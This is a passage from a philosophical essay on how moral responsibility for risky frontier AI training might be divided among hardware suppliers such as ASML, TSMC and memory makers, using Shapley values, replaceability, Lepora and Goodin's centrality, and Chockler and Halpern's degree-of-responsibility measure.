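The ordinary Shapley value would split the £112,008 equally. The court thought the trust was much more to blame for the amputation and assigned 25% of that sum to the bank and 75% to the trust, so the bank bore £81,947 in total and the trust £84,006. Ferey and Dehez point out that this is a weighted Shapley value, which drops symmetry and gives each participant a weight. When everyone is necessary, a participant's share is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

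They find the same procedure in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a later edition of the summary of American law that contains the burning barn example. It recommends that the court first divide the damage by causation into indivisible parts, then assign percentages of responsibility for each part to the parties who caused it.

For AI hardware, the first step, which limits shares by causation, doesn't rule out any division of the loss. Ferey and Dehez require that no group of defendants pay less than the damage it would have done alone, or more than the damage it added. In *Webb*, that meant the bank had to pay at least £53,945. A single hardware stage would have done no damage alone, but it adds all of the damage once the other three are in place, so its share could be anything from zero to the whole loss. The equal quarters come entirely from giving the four stages equal weights.

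Equal weights are reasonable if the suppliers act equally freely, know the same things and have the same aim. But the economist H. Peyton Young, whom Ferey and Dehez quote, warned that symmetry is not plausible when the participants differ in some other respect that ought to matter. Anyone who thinks suppliers should bear larger shares the harder they are to replace believes difficulty of replacement is such a respect.

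### Dividing blame

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the Shapley value to divide blame instead of money. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of the men overfish. Each man expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would almost certainly achieve nothing. A measure based only on what he could have changed by himself therefore gives him almost no blame. Yet the fishermen are clearly to blame as a group if they could easily have agreed on limits.

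So Friedenberg and Halpern measure the blame of groups first. A group's blame is how much it could have lowered the outcome's probability by coordinating, multiplied by (K − c)/K, where c is the extra cost of doing so and K sets how much cost matters. If the group had several alternatives, they use the one that gives the highest result. They then divide the whole group's blame among its members with the Shapley value.

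In the main example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wanted passed. For one member who voted no, changing her vote would have carried a cost of 2,000, and her blame is about 0.073. Another member with the same beliefs but a cost of only 500 has blame of about 0.120. The group's total blame is about 0.390 given either member's beliefs.

This method again gives four necessary suppliers a quarter each, if any one of them could certainly have stopped the training at no cost. The first supplier in each order could have stopped it alone, so the others add nothing, and each supplier comes first in a quarter of the orders. But suppose that refusing would have cost the accelerator designer so much that its blame, measured alone, is only a half. Its share drops to 1/8, and each of the other shares rises to 7/24. Individualism forbids this shift in the other three suppliers'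 responsibility, because nothing about them has changed.

Friedenberg and Halpern also mention a more basic objection from the philosopher David Cooper. A stew's taste comes from the way its ingredients combine, so nobody can say that the onions supplied a fifth of it. Cooper thought that a group's responsibility may likewise be impossible to divide among its members, in which case efficiency fails. AI hardware seems more like the stew than like a bill, since nobody can say that a quarter of an accelerator's speed came from its memory.

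### The share depends on how the chain is cut

Even if responsibility does divide, each supplier gets a quarter only because the list has four items. Advanced packaging, which has so far counted as part of fabrication, is just as necessary and could be listed separately. Each of the five stages would then carry a fifth of the responsibility. Without either company changing what it does, ASML's share would fall from 25 percent to 20, and TSMC's would rise from 25 to 40 because it would supply two of the stages.

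Counting more contributors in the supply chain separately lowers ASML's share much further. ASML depends on the optics company Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes EUV components exclusively for ASML, and on lasers from Trumpf, as the AI Futures Project describes. Most of ASML's 5,100 suppliers are surely replaceable, but the table shows what its share would be if every contributor counted were necessary.

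| Contributors counted | Number | ASML's share |
|---|---|---|
| The four stages | 4 | 25% |
| The four stages, with packaging separate | 5 | 20% |
| The four stages, plus Zeiss SMT and Trumpf | 6 | 16.7% |
| The four stages, plus all of ASML's suppliers | 5,104 | 0.02% |

The people behind the suppliers could also be on the list. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) includes a puzzle by Ozzie Gooen in which Emma rescues puppies from a pond with a stranger's help. Her ancestors were also necessary for the rescue, and if they all count, her share is infinitesimal. On Zimmerman's view, counting such remote contributors risked making far too many people fully responsible, whereas sharing responsibility equally risks leaving everyone with almost none.

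Mergers and splits cause the same trouble. In another of the puzzles, one organisation pulls 30 puppies out of the water and a second dries them. Both are necessary, so each gets credit for 15. The second organisation then turns its towel department into a separate body, and each of the three gets credit for 10. The two drying organisations now have credit for 20 between them, although they dry no more puppies than before. This violates a condition Sempere calls "irrelevance of cabals", which requires that a merged group receive exactly what its members would have received separately.

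When blame is divided equally, companies can reduce their combined share by merging. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, which made its light sources. Suppose that Cymer was irreplaceable and that each of the other three stages had one supplier. The purchase then reduced the number of necessary companies from five to four, and cut ASML and Cymer's combined share of the blame from two-fifths to a quarter. It also raised the share of each of the other three companies from a fifth to a quarter, although they had no part in the deal.

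### Three ways to fix the number

Most people on the long list did nothing unusual, so one proposal is to count only departures from what is normal. This works well in court. Ferey and Dehez use as their baseline the "normal course of events", in which none of the defendants acts wrongfully, so Emma's parents would not be counted.

What counts as normal is much less clear for hardware. If "normal" means typical or lawful, selling lithography machines is normal for ASML, and all four suppliers count as background conditions. If it means morally acceptable, and knowingly supplying dangerous training is not, then Zeiss SMT must be included with the four if it knows what its optics make possible. Neither reading identifies exactly the four stages. The proposal also has an odd implication. If memory stacks were minerals, mined like salt, they would be a normal feature of the world and therefore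 background, and ASML's share of responsibility would rise from a quarter to a third.

Another proposal is to count only agents who know enough about what they are contributing to. This excludes Emma's grandparents and any valve maker that sells through a distributor. Suppose that 50 contributors are necessary, but only the four main suppliers understand what their products are for. Those four each get a quarter of the responsibility. ASML, one of the four, could then reduce its share to 2 percent just by writing to the other 46 and explaining what their products are for.

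The ignorant contributors could stay in the count as causes that nobody is responsible for, like the rifle on the shelf. ASML's share would then not depend on what other firms know. This is consistent but hard to believe, because ASML's share would be 2 percent from the start, and the four main suppliers, who knew exactly what they were making possible, would have only 8 percent between them.

The third proposal, which seems the best, is to divide responsibility equally among the four stages and then divide each stage's quarter among its firms. If memory makers divided theirs by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix would bear about 12.5 percent of the total, Samsung about 8 and Micron about 4.5. ASML, Zeiss SMT and Trumpf could divide the lithography quarter in any way without changing the other stages' shares, and a purchase like ASML's of Cymer would no longer shift responsibility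 onto memory makers.

This keeps each stage's share from changing with what happens inside the others, but it does not settle how many stages there are. Packaging could still be a fifth. Etching and deposition machines are as necessary to a fab as lithography machines, but they have no stage of their own. Lithography presumably has one because a single firm controls the EUV machines. If so, the list of four reflects a judgement about which inputs are hardest to replace, and the division depends on replaceability even though it was meant not to.

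This may not matter for sharing costs, because companies that set up a compensation fund could agree on a list of stages in advance, and any sensible list would do. But how responsible ASML is for imposing a risk should not depend on such an agreement.

### Parfit's objection

Dividing what people do together into shares can also lead them to do the wrong thing. Derek Parfit (1984) made this objection in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. The first mistake he describes is the "Share-of-the-Total View", the idea that each person produces only a share of a joint result.

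In one of his cases, a hundred people will die unless you and three other rescuers all join a mission. Nobody else could take your place. You could instead go elsewhere and save fifty other people by yourself. If you join the mission, your share of the result is 100/4, or 25 lives, which is fewer than 50, so the Share-of-the-Total View implies that you should go elsewhere. But then a hundred people die instead of fifty.

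Parfit considers a repair. By joining, you also raise what the other three achieve from nothing to 25 lives each. If you add those 75 to your own 25, you get 100, which leads to the right choice. But the same sum credits each of the others with 100 lives too, so it is no longer a way of sharing the total. He concludes that you should simply compare what would happen if you joined with what would happen if you didn't. (In a 1988 draft, Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, took back a different one of his five charges, that it is a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together.)

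The same arithmetic applies to a supplier whose refusal alone would prevent a harm that four suppliers would otherwise cause together. Suppose the harm is expected to kill 100 people, and the money the supplier would lose by refusing could save 50 lives if it went to hospitals. A supplier that counted only its quarter of the deaths, 25, would keep selling and fund the hospitals, and 50 more people would die than if it had refused.

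A blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), treats the matter as settled since 1984 and adds another objection. Suppose you pay $100 to have life-saving medicine delivered. You would share the credit with a person who delivered it but keep all of it if a robot did, so hiring the robot seems twice as good. This is a fair objection to dividing credit among agents only, but it does not apply to the partial-cause account, which counts the robot's delivery as a cause just as much as the person's.

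One reader commented on the post that assigning credit and deciding what to do are different tasks, and that Parfit's argument concerns only the second. This seems right. The four rescuers can split the credit equally after the mission, and none of them needs to consider the size of that share when deciding whether to go.

The Shapley value can guide choices better than a plain quarter does if the calculation includes your alternative. For the rescue, Sempere does this by valuing any incomplete group with you in it at 50. You then add 100 if you arrive last and 50 otherwise, an average of 62.5. This beats the 50 you would get by going elsewhere, so you join. But the method fails when the other people have already acted. Sempere quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a donor whose partner has already paid for half of a project. Completing it would produce 15 units of value, and giving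 elsewhere would produce 10. A simple use of the Shapley value favours the 10, because it divides the 15 between the donor and a partner whose money is already spent.

Equal shares are easier to defend as a way of dividing blame or costs than as a guide to what each supplier should do. On this view, each of four suppliers can still be assigned a quarter of the blame or the costs, but none can defend a sale by pointing out that the other three were equally necessary. If a supplier's refusal would have prevented the whole risk, its reason to refuse was as strong as if it had been the only supplier.

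## The case for shares weighted by how hard a contributor is to replace

A surgeon and a nurse operate on a patient who needs both of them to survive. The hospital could have found another nurse within the hour, but it would have had to postpone the operation if the surgeon had fallen ill, so many people would give the surgeon more than half the credit. By the same reasoning, when several suppliers contribute to a wrong, the one that is hardest to replace bears the most responsibility for it.

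The Shapley value gives this result once the other nurse is included. Suppose the hospital has one surgeon and two nurses, and the team needs the surgeon and either nurse. The three can arrive in six orders. The surgeon completes the team in four of them and each nurse in one, so the surgeon's share is 2/3 and each nurse's is 1/6. The hardware stages got equal quarters only because each stage was assumed to have a single supplier.

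### What makes a contribution essential

The best philosophical statement of the idea is in Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), where complicity means contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. The book calls a contribution "definitely essential" if the wrong could not happen without it, and "potentially essential" if some ways the wrong could happen require it and others do not. A backup assassin is potentially essential, because the killing will depend on her if the first assassin's gun jams.

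They turn this into a measure called *centrality*:

centrality = probability of the ways in which the wrong depends on the act ÷ probability of all the ways in which the wrong might happen.

Suppose a designer sells accelerators to a training programme, and there is an 80 percent chance that a rival would have filled the order if the designer had refused. The training depends on the sale only in the other 20 percent of cases, so the sale has a centrality of 0.2. If nobody could have replaced ASML, its sale has a centrality of 1. On this reading, centrality is one minus the chance that another supplier would have stepped in.

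Centrality is a grade, so different contributors' scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. Four monopolists, for example, would each score 1. Anyone who wants to turn these scores into shares has to add the requirement that they sum to a fixed total.

The measure also applies only to people who help with someone else's wrong. Lepora and Goodin's 2017 précis, *On complicity and compromise*, separates these helpers from "co-principals", who carry out a wrong together and each bear full responsibility. Without this restriction, the measure would give an absurd measure of guilt for a firing squad of four, where any one bullet would kill. The victim's death depends on a particular marksman only if the other three rifles jam. If each rifle jams one time in ten, independently, that happens one time in a thousand, so the marksman's centrality would be 0.001.

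Hardware companies mostly help with what a developer does, so centrality would apply to them. Google is an exception because it trains frontier models itself. Other cases may be harder to classify. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* counts consultants who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime as co-principals, and a designer that tailored its chips to one developer's plans might be in a similar position.

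Lepora and Goodin also consider proximity, which depends on how many choices and chance events lie between the act and the wrong. The more there are, the less certain it is that the act will lead to the wrong, and the less responsible the contributor is. A remote act may still count for more if it is hard to undo, because it can lock in the steps that follow. ASML's contribution is central because ASML is hard to replace, but it is also remote. After ASML sells a machine, a manufacturer still has to make the wafers, a designer has to order chips, and a developer has to decide to train a model. A memory maker is easier to replace but closer to the training. Someone could therefore accept the whole framework and still doubt that ASML bears the most responsibility.

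### Seven suppliers

The Shapley value does produce shares, and a case with seven firms shows how they depend on competition. One firm sells lithography machines, one fabricates chips, two design accelerators and three make memory. All seven sell to the same training programme. Capacity is ample, so the programme needs only one of the designers and one of the memory makers.

The seven firms can arrive in 7! = 5,040 orders. A firm's share is the fraction of those orders in which its arrival completes a working supply chain.

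A memory maker completes the chain if both monopolists and at least one designer come before it and the other two memory makers come after it. If only one designer comes before it, there are 2 × 3! × 3! = 72 such orders, since it can be either designer, and three firms come before the memory maker and three after. If both designers come before it, there are 4! × 2! = 48, since four firms come before and two after. The memory maker therefore completes the chain in 120 of the 5,040 possible orders, or 1/42.

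A designer needs both monopolists and at least one memory maker before it, and its rival after it. With one, two or three memory makers already there, the counts are:

(3 × 3! × 3!) + (3 × 4! × 2!) + (5! × 1!) = 108 + 144 + 120 = 372, and 372/5,040 = 31/420.

A monopolist needs the other monopolist, at least one designer and at least one memory maker before it. With one designer already there, the counts for one, two and three memory makers are

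(6 × 3! × 3!) + (6 × 4! × 2!) + (2 × 5! × 1!) = 216 + 288 + 240 = 744.

With both designers there, they are

(3 × 4! × 2!) + (3 × 5! × 1!) + (6! × 0!) = 144 + 360 + 720 = 1,224.

Together that makes 1,968 orders, and 1,968/5,040 = 41/105.

| Stage | Firms | Share of each firm | Share of the stage | Share of the stage if all four were monopolies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 1 | 41/105 (0.390) | 0.390 | 0.25 |
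| Fabrication | 1 | 41/105 (0.390) | 0.390 | 0.25 |
| Accelerator design | 2 | 31/420 (0.074) | 0.148 | 0.25 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | 1/42 (0.024) | 0.071 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to 1. In 420ths, the four stages have 164 + 164 + 62 + 30 = 420.

Shares weighted by how hard a contributor is to replace depend less on the number of contributors listed than equal shares do. Suppose there are four monopolists and a hundred makers of a standard screw, any one of which would have been enough. The hundred screw makers together bear about one part in 4.6 million of the responsibility, so leaving them off the list hardly changes the other shares. But leaving off a contributor that nobody could replace, as may be true of Carl Zeiss SMT, would still change them substantially.

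The shares also change in a way that is hard to justify. Four monopolists each start with a share of 0.25. When a second designer enters the market, the two designers drop to 0.05 each, and the other three firms rise to 0.30. When two more memory makers enter, the lithography company and the chipmaker rise again, to 0.390 each, and each designer goes back up to 0.074. The lithography company's share has risen by more than half because other companies started competing with one another, even though it sold the same machines and was necessary for the training throughout.

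Individualism rules this out. Centrality avoids the problem because the lithography company scores 1 throughout. A designer's score falls when a rival appears, but the rival changes whether the training depends on that designer, and this dependence is arguably a fact about how the designer relates to the outcome.

### Revenue, knowledge and control

Replaceability is easy to confuse with other things that might make a supplier more responsible. The psychology paper *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) distinguishes how much a person contributed, how much difference the contribution made, and how easily someone else could have made it. Its example is the film *Ocean's 8*, in which a gang robs a gala. The robbery needs both a hacker and a pickpocket, whose contributions can't be measured on one scale. The thieves split the loot equally, even though the gang could easily have found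 another pickpocket.

Revenue doesn't measure how hard a supplier is to replace either. In the seven-firm example, each memory maker bears 1/42 of the responsibility. Dividing the memory stage's share in proportion to revenue would give SK Hynix nearly three times as much as Micron, although either could have supplied the whole programme. Conversely, a firm that makes an irreplaceable valve may earn very little from it. Revenue is relevant to liability, since a company that profits from a wrong may owe more towards repairing it, but a company can profit from something it did little to bring about.

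A supplier that is hard to replace does not necessarily have more knowledge or control, either. It may not know what its product is for, while a supplier with ten competitors may know exactly. Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who help plan a wrong from people who only follow the plan. One scientist might help plan a nuclear bomb while another does a technical job on it purely for pay. The second could be essential to the bomb without having had any say in whether to build it. ASML could be in that position in frontier training, while a chip designer that advises developers on their next training run has more influence and more rivals.

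Lepora and Goodin therefore treat a helper's blame as a function of four things: how bad the wrong is, whether the helper is responsible for the contributing act, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle gives the formula as

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Centrality is one part of "contribution". "Responsibility" here covers only the helper's freedom and knowledge. A helper with no responsibility in this sense bears no blame, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint.

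Suppose, using invented numbers, that the badness is 1 and two suppliers are both fully responsible for what they sold. One is almost irreplaceable, so its contribution is 0.9, but it doesn't care what developers do with its product, so its shared purpose is 0. The other has a contribution of only 0.3 but wants the dangerous training to go ahead, so its shared purpose is 0.7. Their blame comes to 0.9 and 1.0, so the more replaceable supplier is more to blame.

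### "Someone else would have sold it"

If a supplier's responsibility shrinks as its rivals multiply, every seller in a competitive market seems to have an excuse. The political theorist Christensen calls this excuse the "inconsequence argument" in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. After the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States.

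Some philosophers accept the excuse of making no difference when it is true. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, Jonathan Glover argued in 1975 that an act that really makes no difference is not wrong. But he thought people claim this far too readily. They confuse making a small difference with making none, as when someone says that a donation won't end a famine and forgets that it might save one person. They also overlook indirect effects, such as when a vote for a losing party may not change who wins, but the party can go into a spiral of decline if nobody votes for it. Glover considered whether it would be better to keep the principle secret, since people who knew of it would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour.

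Others reject the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, even when it is true. Christensen discusses a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him. Christensen notes that Jim has to intend the death to get his jellybeans, whereas an arms exporter gets paid whether or not anyone fires the weapons. Hardware companies also get paid whether or not their products are used to do harm, so the case does not prove that the excuse fails for them.

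One better reply for defenders of weighting by replaceability is that rivals rarely replace a seller completely. Christensen notes that an exporter would have to find out how much the buyer wants and when, whether other suppliers can deliver that much in time, whether their governments will let them, and what they charge. Price matters even if rivals have plenty of stock. A developer with a budget of 100 buys 10 units at a price of 10. If another seller's presence lowers the price to 8, the developer buys 12.5, and no one would have supplied the extra 2.5 without that seller. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues similarly in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that even if half of the harm from taking a harmful job would have happened anyway, the other half can still be a lot.

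Christensen himself replies that selling can add to the harm other sellers do, rather than replace it. Each country that offers to arm a brutal regime insults the regime's victims, even if another country makes the sale. This argument is persuasive for tear gas. People at risk from frontier training could also feel insulted by a chip company's sales pitch, but the insult seems minor compared with the risk.

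The more basic difficulty is that if every supplier has a perfect backup, every supplier has a centrality of zero, and a grave wrong can take place with none of them responsible to any degree. The Shapley value prevents this by keeping the total at 1, so competition divides responsibility among more suppliers without eliminating it. If each of the four stages has ten sellers, any one of which could supply that stage, each of the forty sellers bears 1/40 of the responsibility.

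But that only works if all forty firms are on the list, and some of them may not have sold anything. Suppose one memory maker filled the order and nine others could have. If all ten count, each of the nine that didn't sell bears as much responsibility as the one that did. If only the seller counts, its rivals no longer reduce its share, so its share no longer depends on how easily it could be replaced.

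A weighted Shapley value can fix this. It divides responsibility among only the firms that sold, giving each a weight of one minus its replaceability. Suppose there is one seller at each stage, with a replaceability of 0 in lithography and fabrication, 0.8 in design and 0.9 in memory. The weights are then 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each by their total, 2.3, gives shares of 43.5, 43.5, 8.7 and 4.3 percent. If all four sellers are equally replaceable, each bears a quarter of the responsibility, even if their replaceability is 0.99. So the excuse of being replaceable helps a seller only if it is more replaceable than the others.

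But if replacement is certain at every stage, all the weights are zero and the formula gives no answer. The method also fixes the total responsibility in advance, an assumption Zimmerman rejected.

A simpler test of whether a seller can excuse itself by pointing to its rivals is whether it would have made the sale without them. Christensen distinguishes exporters who sell only when they expect the sale to make no difference from those who would sell regardless. Exporters of the second kind can't sincerely say that they sold because of their rivals.

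### A penalty for being better

ASML is hard to replace because it makes a machine that nobody else has managed to sell. Weighting responsibility by how hard a firm is to replace seems to penalize ASML for that, while a mediocre firm with many equals gets a smaller share.

The defender can point out that the weighting applies to credit as well as blame. If frontier training turned out to be a great benefit, ASML would get more of the credit, just as the surgeon does. The defender can also argue that the only locksmith in town who can open a vault has a power over the burglary that one of twenty such locksmiths doesn't have, so holding him to account for how he uses that power doesn't punish him for his skill.

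This reply works best when a firm earned its position and knows about it. But a firm can also become irreplaceable because its only competitor went bankrupt or because it drove that competitor out of business. The formulas treat all of these cases alike. If the only other designer closes overnight, the remaining one becomes much more responsible for the next order, although it is selling the same chip to the same customer. The defender has to accept this, but can say that the firm can now stop the training by refusing to sell, which it couldn't do the day before.

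### Splitting up and licensing a rival

A firm might also make itself more replaceable on purpose. Suppose the lithography company in the seven-firm example splits in two, and each half could supply the whole programme. Each half then bears about 0.101, so their combined share falls from 0.390 to 0.202. The chipmaker's share rises from 0.390 to 0.492, although the split makes nobody safer.

A firm's combined share rises if it splits into complementary parts, as in the puppy rescue Sempere discusses, but falls if it splits into substitutes. One remedy Sempere mentions is to fix a list of agents and add up the shares of any that act together, which would deal with two halves under common ownership.

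It would not cover licensing. If the lithography company licensed its technology to an independent rival that could supply the whole programme, dangerous training would become harder to stop, yet the company's share of responsibility for it would fall from 0.390 to 0.101.

The best answer is to look at where the rival's ability came from. If the rival could not have built the machines without the licence, then no group without the lithography company can supply the training, even if it includes the rival. The lithography company is still necessary and keeps its 0.390. Unfortunately, the rival then adds nothing to any group, so it bears no responsibility, even if it knowingly sells the machines that the programme uses. It would be more sensible to give the rival part of the lithography company's 0.390, but nothing in the formula justifies doing so.

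### Responsibility for the past or reasons for the future

Lepora and Goodin insist that centrality makes sense only before the event. They argue that because morality is supposed to guide action, people should judge a contribution by what the contributor could and should have expected at the time.

Two of Christensen's cases support them. In one, the evidence suggests that an arms sale will make a difference, because no other supplier seems to be offering the same weapons. The seller goes ahead, but others turn out to have been offering them all along. In the other, the evidence correctly suggests that the sale will make no difference, but the official who approves it never checks the evidence. Neither sale made things worse, yet both people seem to have acted badly. The way they decided counts against them, regardless of what rivals actually had in stock.

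If so, replaceability affects what a supplier ought to do and how much blame it deserves for its decision. It is less clear that replaceability affects responsibility for the outcome. Suppose a shopkeeper knowingly sells a rifle to a murderer, and the shop next door stocks the same model. If that shop had closed for good an hour earlier without the shopkeeper knowing, the shopkeeper would have been irreplaceable, but it is hard to believe he would have been any more responsible for the death.

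The surgeon's case is also less helpful than it looks. If a strike left a town with ten surgeons and one nurse, a patient would have special reason to be grateful that the nurse came to work. But few people would give her most of the credit for the surgery if it went exactly as before. The original intuition was probably partly about the surgeon's skill rather than scarcity.

A defender can answer that being responsible for an outcome just means being someone on whom it depended, and that the outcome depended more on the nurse during the strike. On that view, however, an assassin with a reliable backup on the roof is hardly responsible for the death of the man he shoots. Lepora and Goodin can avoid this result by calling the assassin a principal, to whom centrality does not apply, but they cannot say the same about the shopkeeper, who is only a helper. Replaceability therefore seems a better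 measure of how strong a reason each supplier had to refuse than of each supplier's share of responsibility for what they all helped to bring about.

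## Redundant contributors and degrees of causation

In Two Assassins, A makes no difference to whether V dies, because B's bullet would have killed V anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes A less responsible. For AI hardware, the disagreement matters most among suppliers at the same stage of production, since a memory maker with two rivals may be redundant in a way that ASML is not.

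Zimmerman thinks A is fully responsible both in Two Assassins and in Hardy Victim, where it takes both bullets to kill V. He pointed out that if redundancy were an excuse, wrongdoers could escape responsibility by inviting "a few more friends to participate". On the partial-cause account, A is fully responsible in Two Assassins but only partly responsible in Hardy Victim. By contrast, Chockler and Halpern's proposed measure gives A the maximum score of 1 in Hardy Victim and only 1/2 in Two Assassins.

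### Counting the changes that would make an act decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the act. If the act was necessary, N is 0 and the degree is 1. If it wasn't a cause at all, the degree is 0.

In an election with eleven voters, if the winner gets six votes to five, each of his six supporters is decisive, so each has a degree of 1. If he wins 10–1, none of them is decisive, because he would still have won 9–2 if one supporter had switched sides. Four supporters would have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before a fifth supporter's vote could decide the result, so N is 4 and each of the ten has a degree of 1/5. In an 11–0 vote, each voter has a degree of 1/6.

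In Two Assassins, V's death would depend on A's shot if B had not fired. That is one change, which gives A his 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what the agent knew or ought to have known. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

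A memory maker is more likely to be unsure about its rivals. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that two rivals have each sold a training programme all the memory it needs, and a 20 percent chance that nobody else could supply any. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its degree of blame would be 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.47. Its centrality, in Lepora and Goodin's sense, would be only 0.2.

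### Does the measure treat responsibility as a pie?

Critics think Chockler and Halpern make the mistake Zimmerman warned against, which philosophers now call the pie fallacy. These critics suspect that a voter in the 10–1 election seems less responsible only because more people share the responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern supply some evidence for this suspicion. They acknowledge that responsibility may also seem more spread out when a motion passes 100–99 than when a single voter passes it 1–0. Their measure gives every winning voter a degree of 1 in both cases, because each was decisive. Redundancy therefore can't explain why the hundred seem less responsible, and the obvious explanation is that there are more of them.

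This objection works better against the intuition behind the measure than against the formula. The formula does not divide a fixed total, since the winners' degrees add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to 2 in the 10–1 vote. It also treats other causes the same whether or not they are people. If a falling rifle had fired the second bullet in Two Assassins, A would still have a degree of 1/2. But if people's intuitions about the 10–1 vote come from thinking of responsibility as a fixed total, the measure loses its main support.

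Defenders could reply that the measure doesn't have to account for the 100–99 vote. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the measure as an attempt to capture how responsibility spreads out when several agents contribute and none is decisive, and the 100–99 vote is not a case of that kind. That is fair, but it gives no reason to trust the intuition about the 10–1 vote and not the one about the 100–99 vote. Defenders could also cite Chockler (2016), who points to evidence in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. The critics can accept this evidence, since they think people are making a mistake.

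The most convincing reply is that Chockler and Halpern never meant to measure moral responsibility. They deliberately left out an agent's intentions and alternatives, which they think a moral judgement needs. But if their measure describes only an act's causal connection to an outcome, it takes a further argument to show that a redundant supplier is less morally responsible.

The pie objection applies more directly to formal work that starts with a fixed total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 12 percent, so 0.88 of responsibility remains to be divided. The Shapley value assigns 0.64 to the car that was more likely to stop if it braked, and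 0.24 to the other. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

*Graded causation and moral responsibility* (Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, 2024) suggests another reason why redundant contributors seem less responsible. If a thousand companies each dump enough chemicals into a river to kill its fish, dumping starts to look normal. It is harder to behave well when nobody else does, so each company may have a partial excuse. That excuse comes from the pressure to conform, not from the redundancy. A memory maker could likewise feel less responsible because both of its competitors also sell to AI companies, whether or not the three are redundant.

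### Rivals who sold and backups who did not

A memory maker might be redundant because its rivals also supplied the training programme, or because they would have done so if the memory maker had refused. Chockler and Halpern's measure can treat these two situations very differently.

The measure counts only changes from what actually happened. When B waits on the roof and A shoots V, B does not fire. If we hold that fixed, V's death depends on A's shot. Holding it fixed changes nothing, so N is 0 and A has a degree of 1.

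If B was certain to fire when A didn't, it might seem unreasonable to imagine B not firing. Chockler and Halpern discuss a version of their definition that excludes unreasonable scenarios. In that version, the death depends on A only if B leaves the roof, which is one change, so A's degree is 1/2. A's degree therefore depends on how one models the situation. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers this an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. A company's rivals are seldom as dependable as B, so it is usually reasonable to imagine them failing to deliver, and the company that made the sale keeps its degree of 1.

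Some contributors act, but another contributor's act brings about the outcome first. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, hold the two equally responsible. They give the example of two assassins who shoot at the same moment, with only the laws of physics determining whose bullet arrives first.

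A memory maker would be in Billy's position if a developer bought its chips as a reserve and never installed them. Baier and colleagues are persuasive about blame, since both assassins tried to kill the victim. But it is harder to accept that the assassin whose bullet arrived too late is responsible for the death rather than for an attempt.

None of these authors writes about AI hardware, so the verdicts in the following table extend their theories to it. The table assumes that lithography has one supplier and that someone supplies the other stages.

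| Supplier | Zimmerman | Partial-cause account | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only lithography supplier | Full | Partial | 1 |
| A memory maker that sold alone, with two backups | Full | Partial | 1, or 1/3 if both backups were certain to step in |
| One of three memory makers that all sold, where any one was enough | Full | Partial, and no less because of the rivals | 1/3 |
| One of three memory makers that all sold, where all three were needed | Full | Partial, and smaller because they split the memory stage | 1 |

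On the partial-cause account, no supplier is fully responsible, because memory is useless without the other three stages. Hardware differs from Two Assassins in this respect. But on the same account, a redundant memory seller is just as responsible as one that sold alone.

The row that describes the real memory makers depends on the outcome in question. For a single training run, it depends on whose memory was in the developer's accelerators. If one company made all of it, the other two were at most backups. If each of the three made part of it, whether any of them was necessary depends on whether a smaller run would have been the same wrong. A developer is unlikely to buy three complete sets of memory when it needs one.

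Across the industry as a whole, all three companies sell HBM, so none is merely a backup. In the earlier example, a programme needs 60 percent of the world's HBM, and we assume that output matches revenue. SK Hynix is necessary, so it has a degree of 1. Samsung would become necessary if Micron dropped out, because SK Hynix alone has only 50 percent. That is one change, so Samsung has a degree of 1/2. Micron also has a degree of 1/2, although it makes only a little more than half as much HBM as Samsung.

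### Counting the combinations that needed an act

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) measures contributions differently. In one of its examples, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although any two of them could have done it. No single walker was necessary or sufficient for the rescue, but all three obviously helped to cause it.

Braham and van Hees therefore use what lawyers call the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without that act. Each walker's act is a cause by this test, because each could have lifted the trunk with one of the others, and neither of the two could have lifted it alone.

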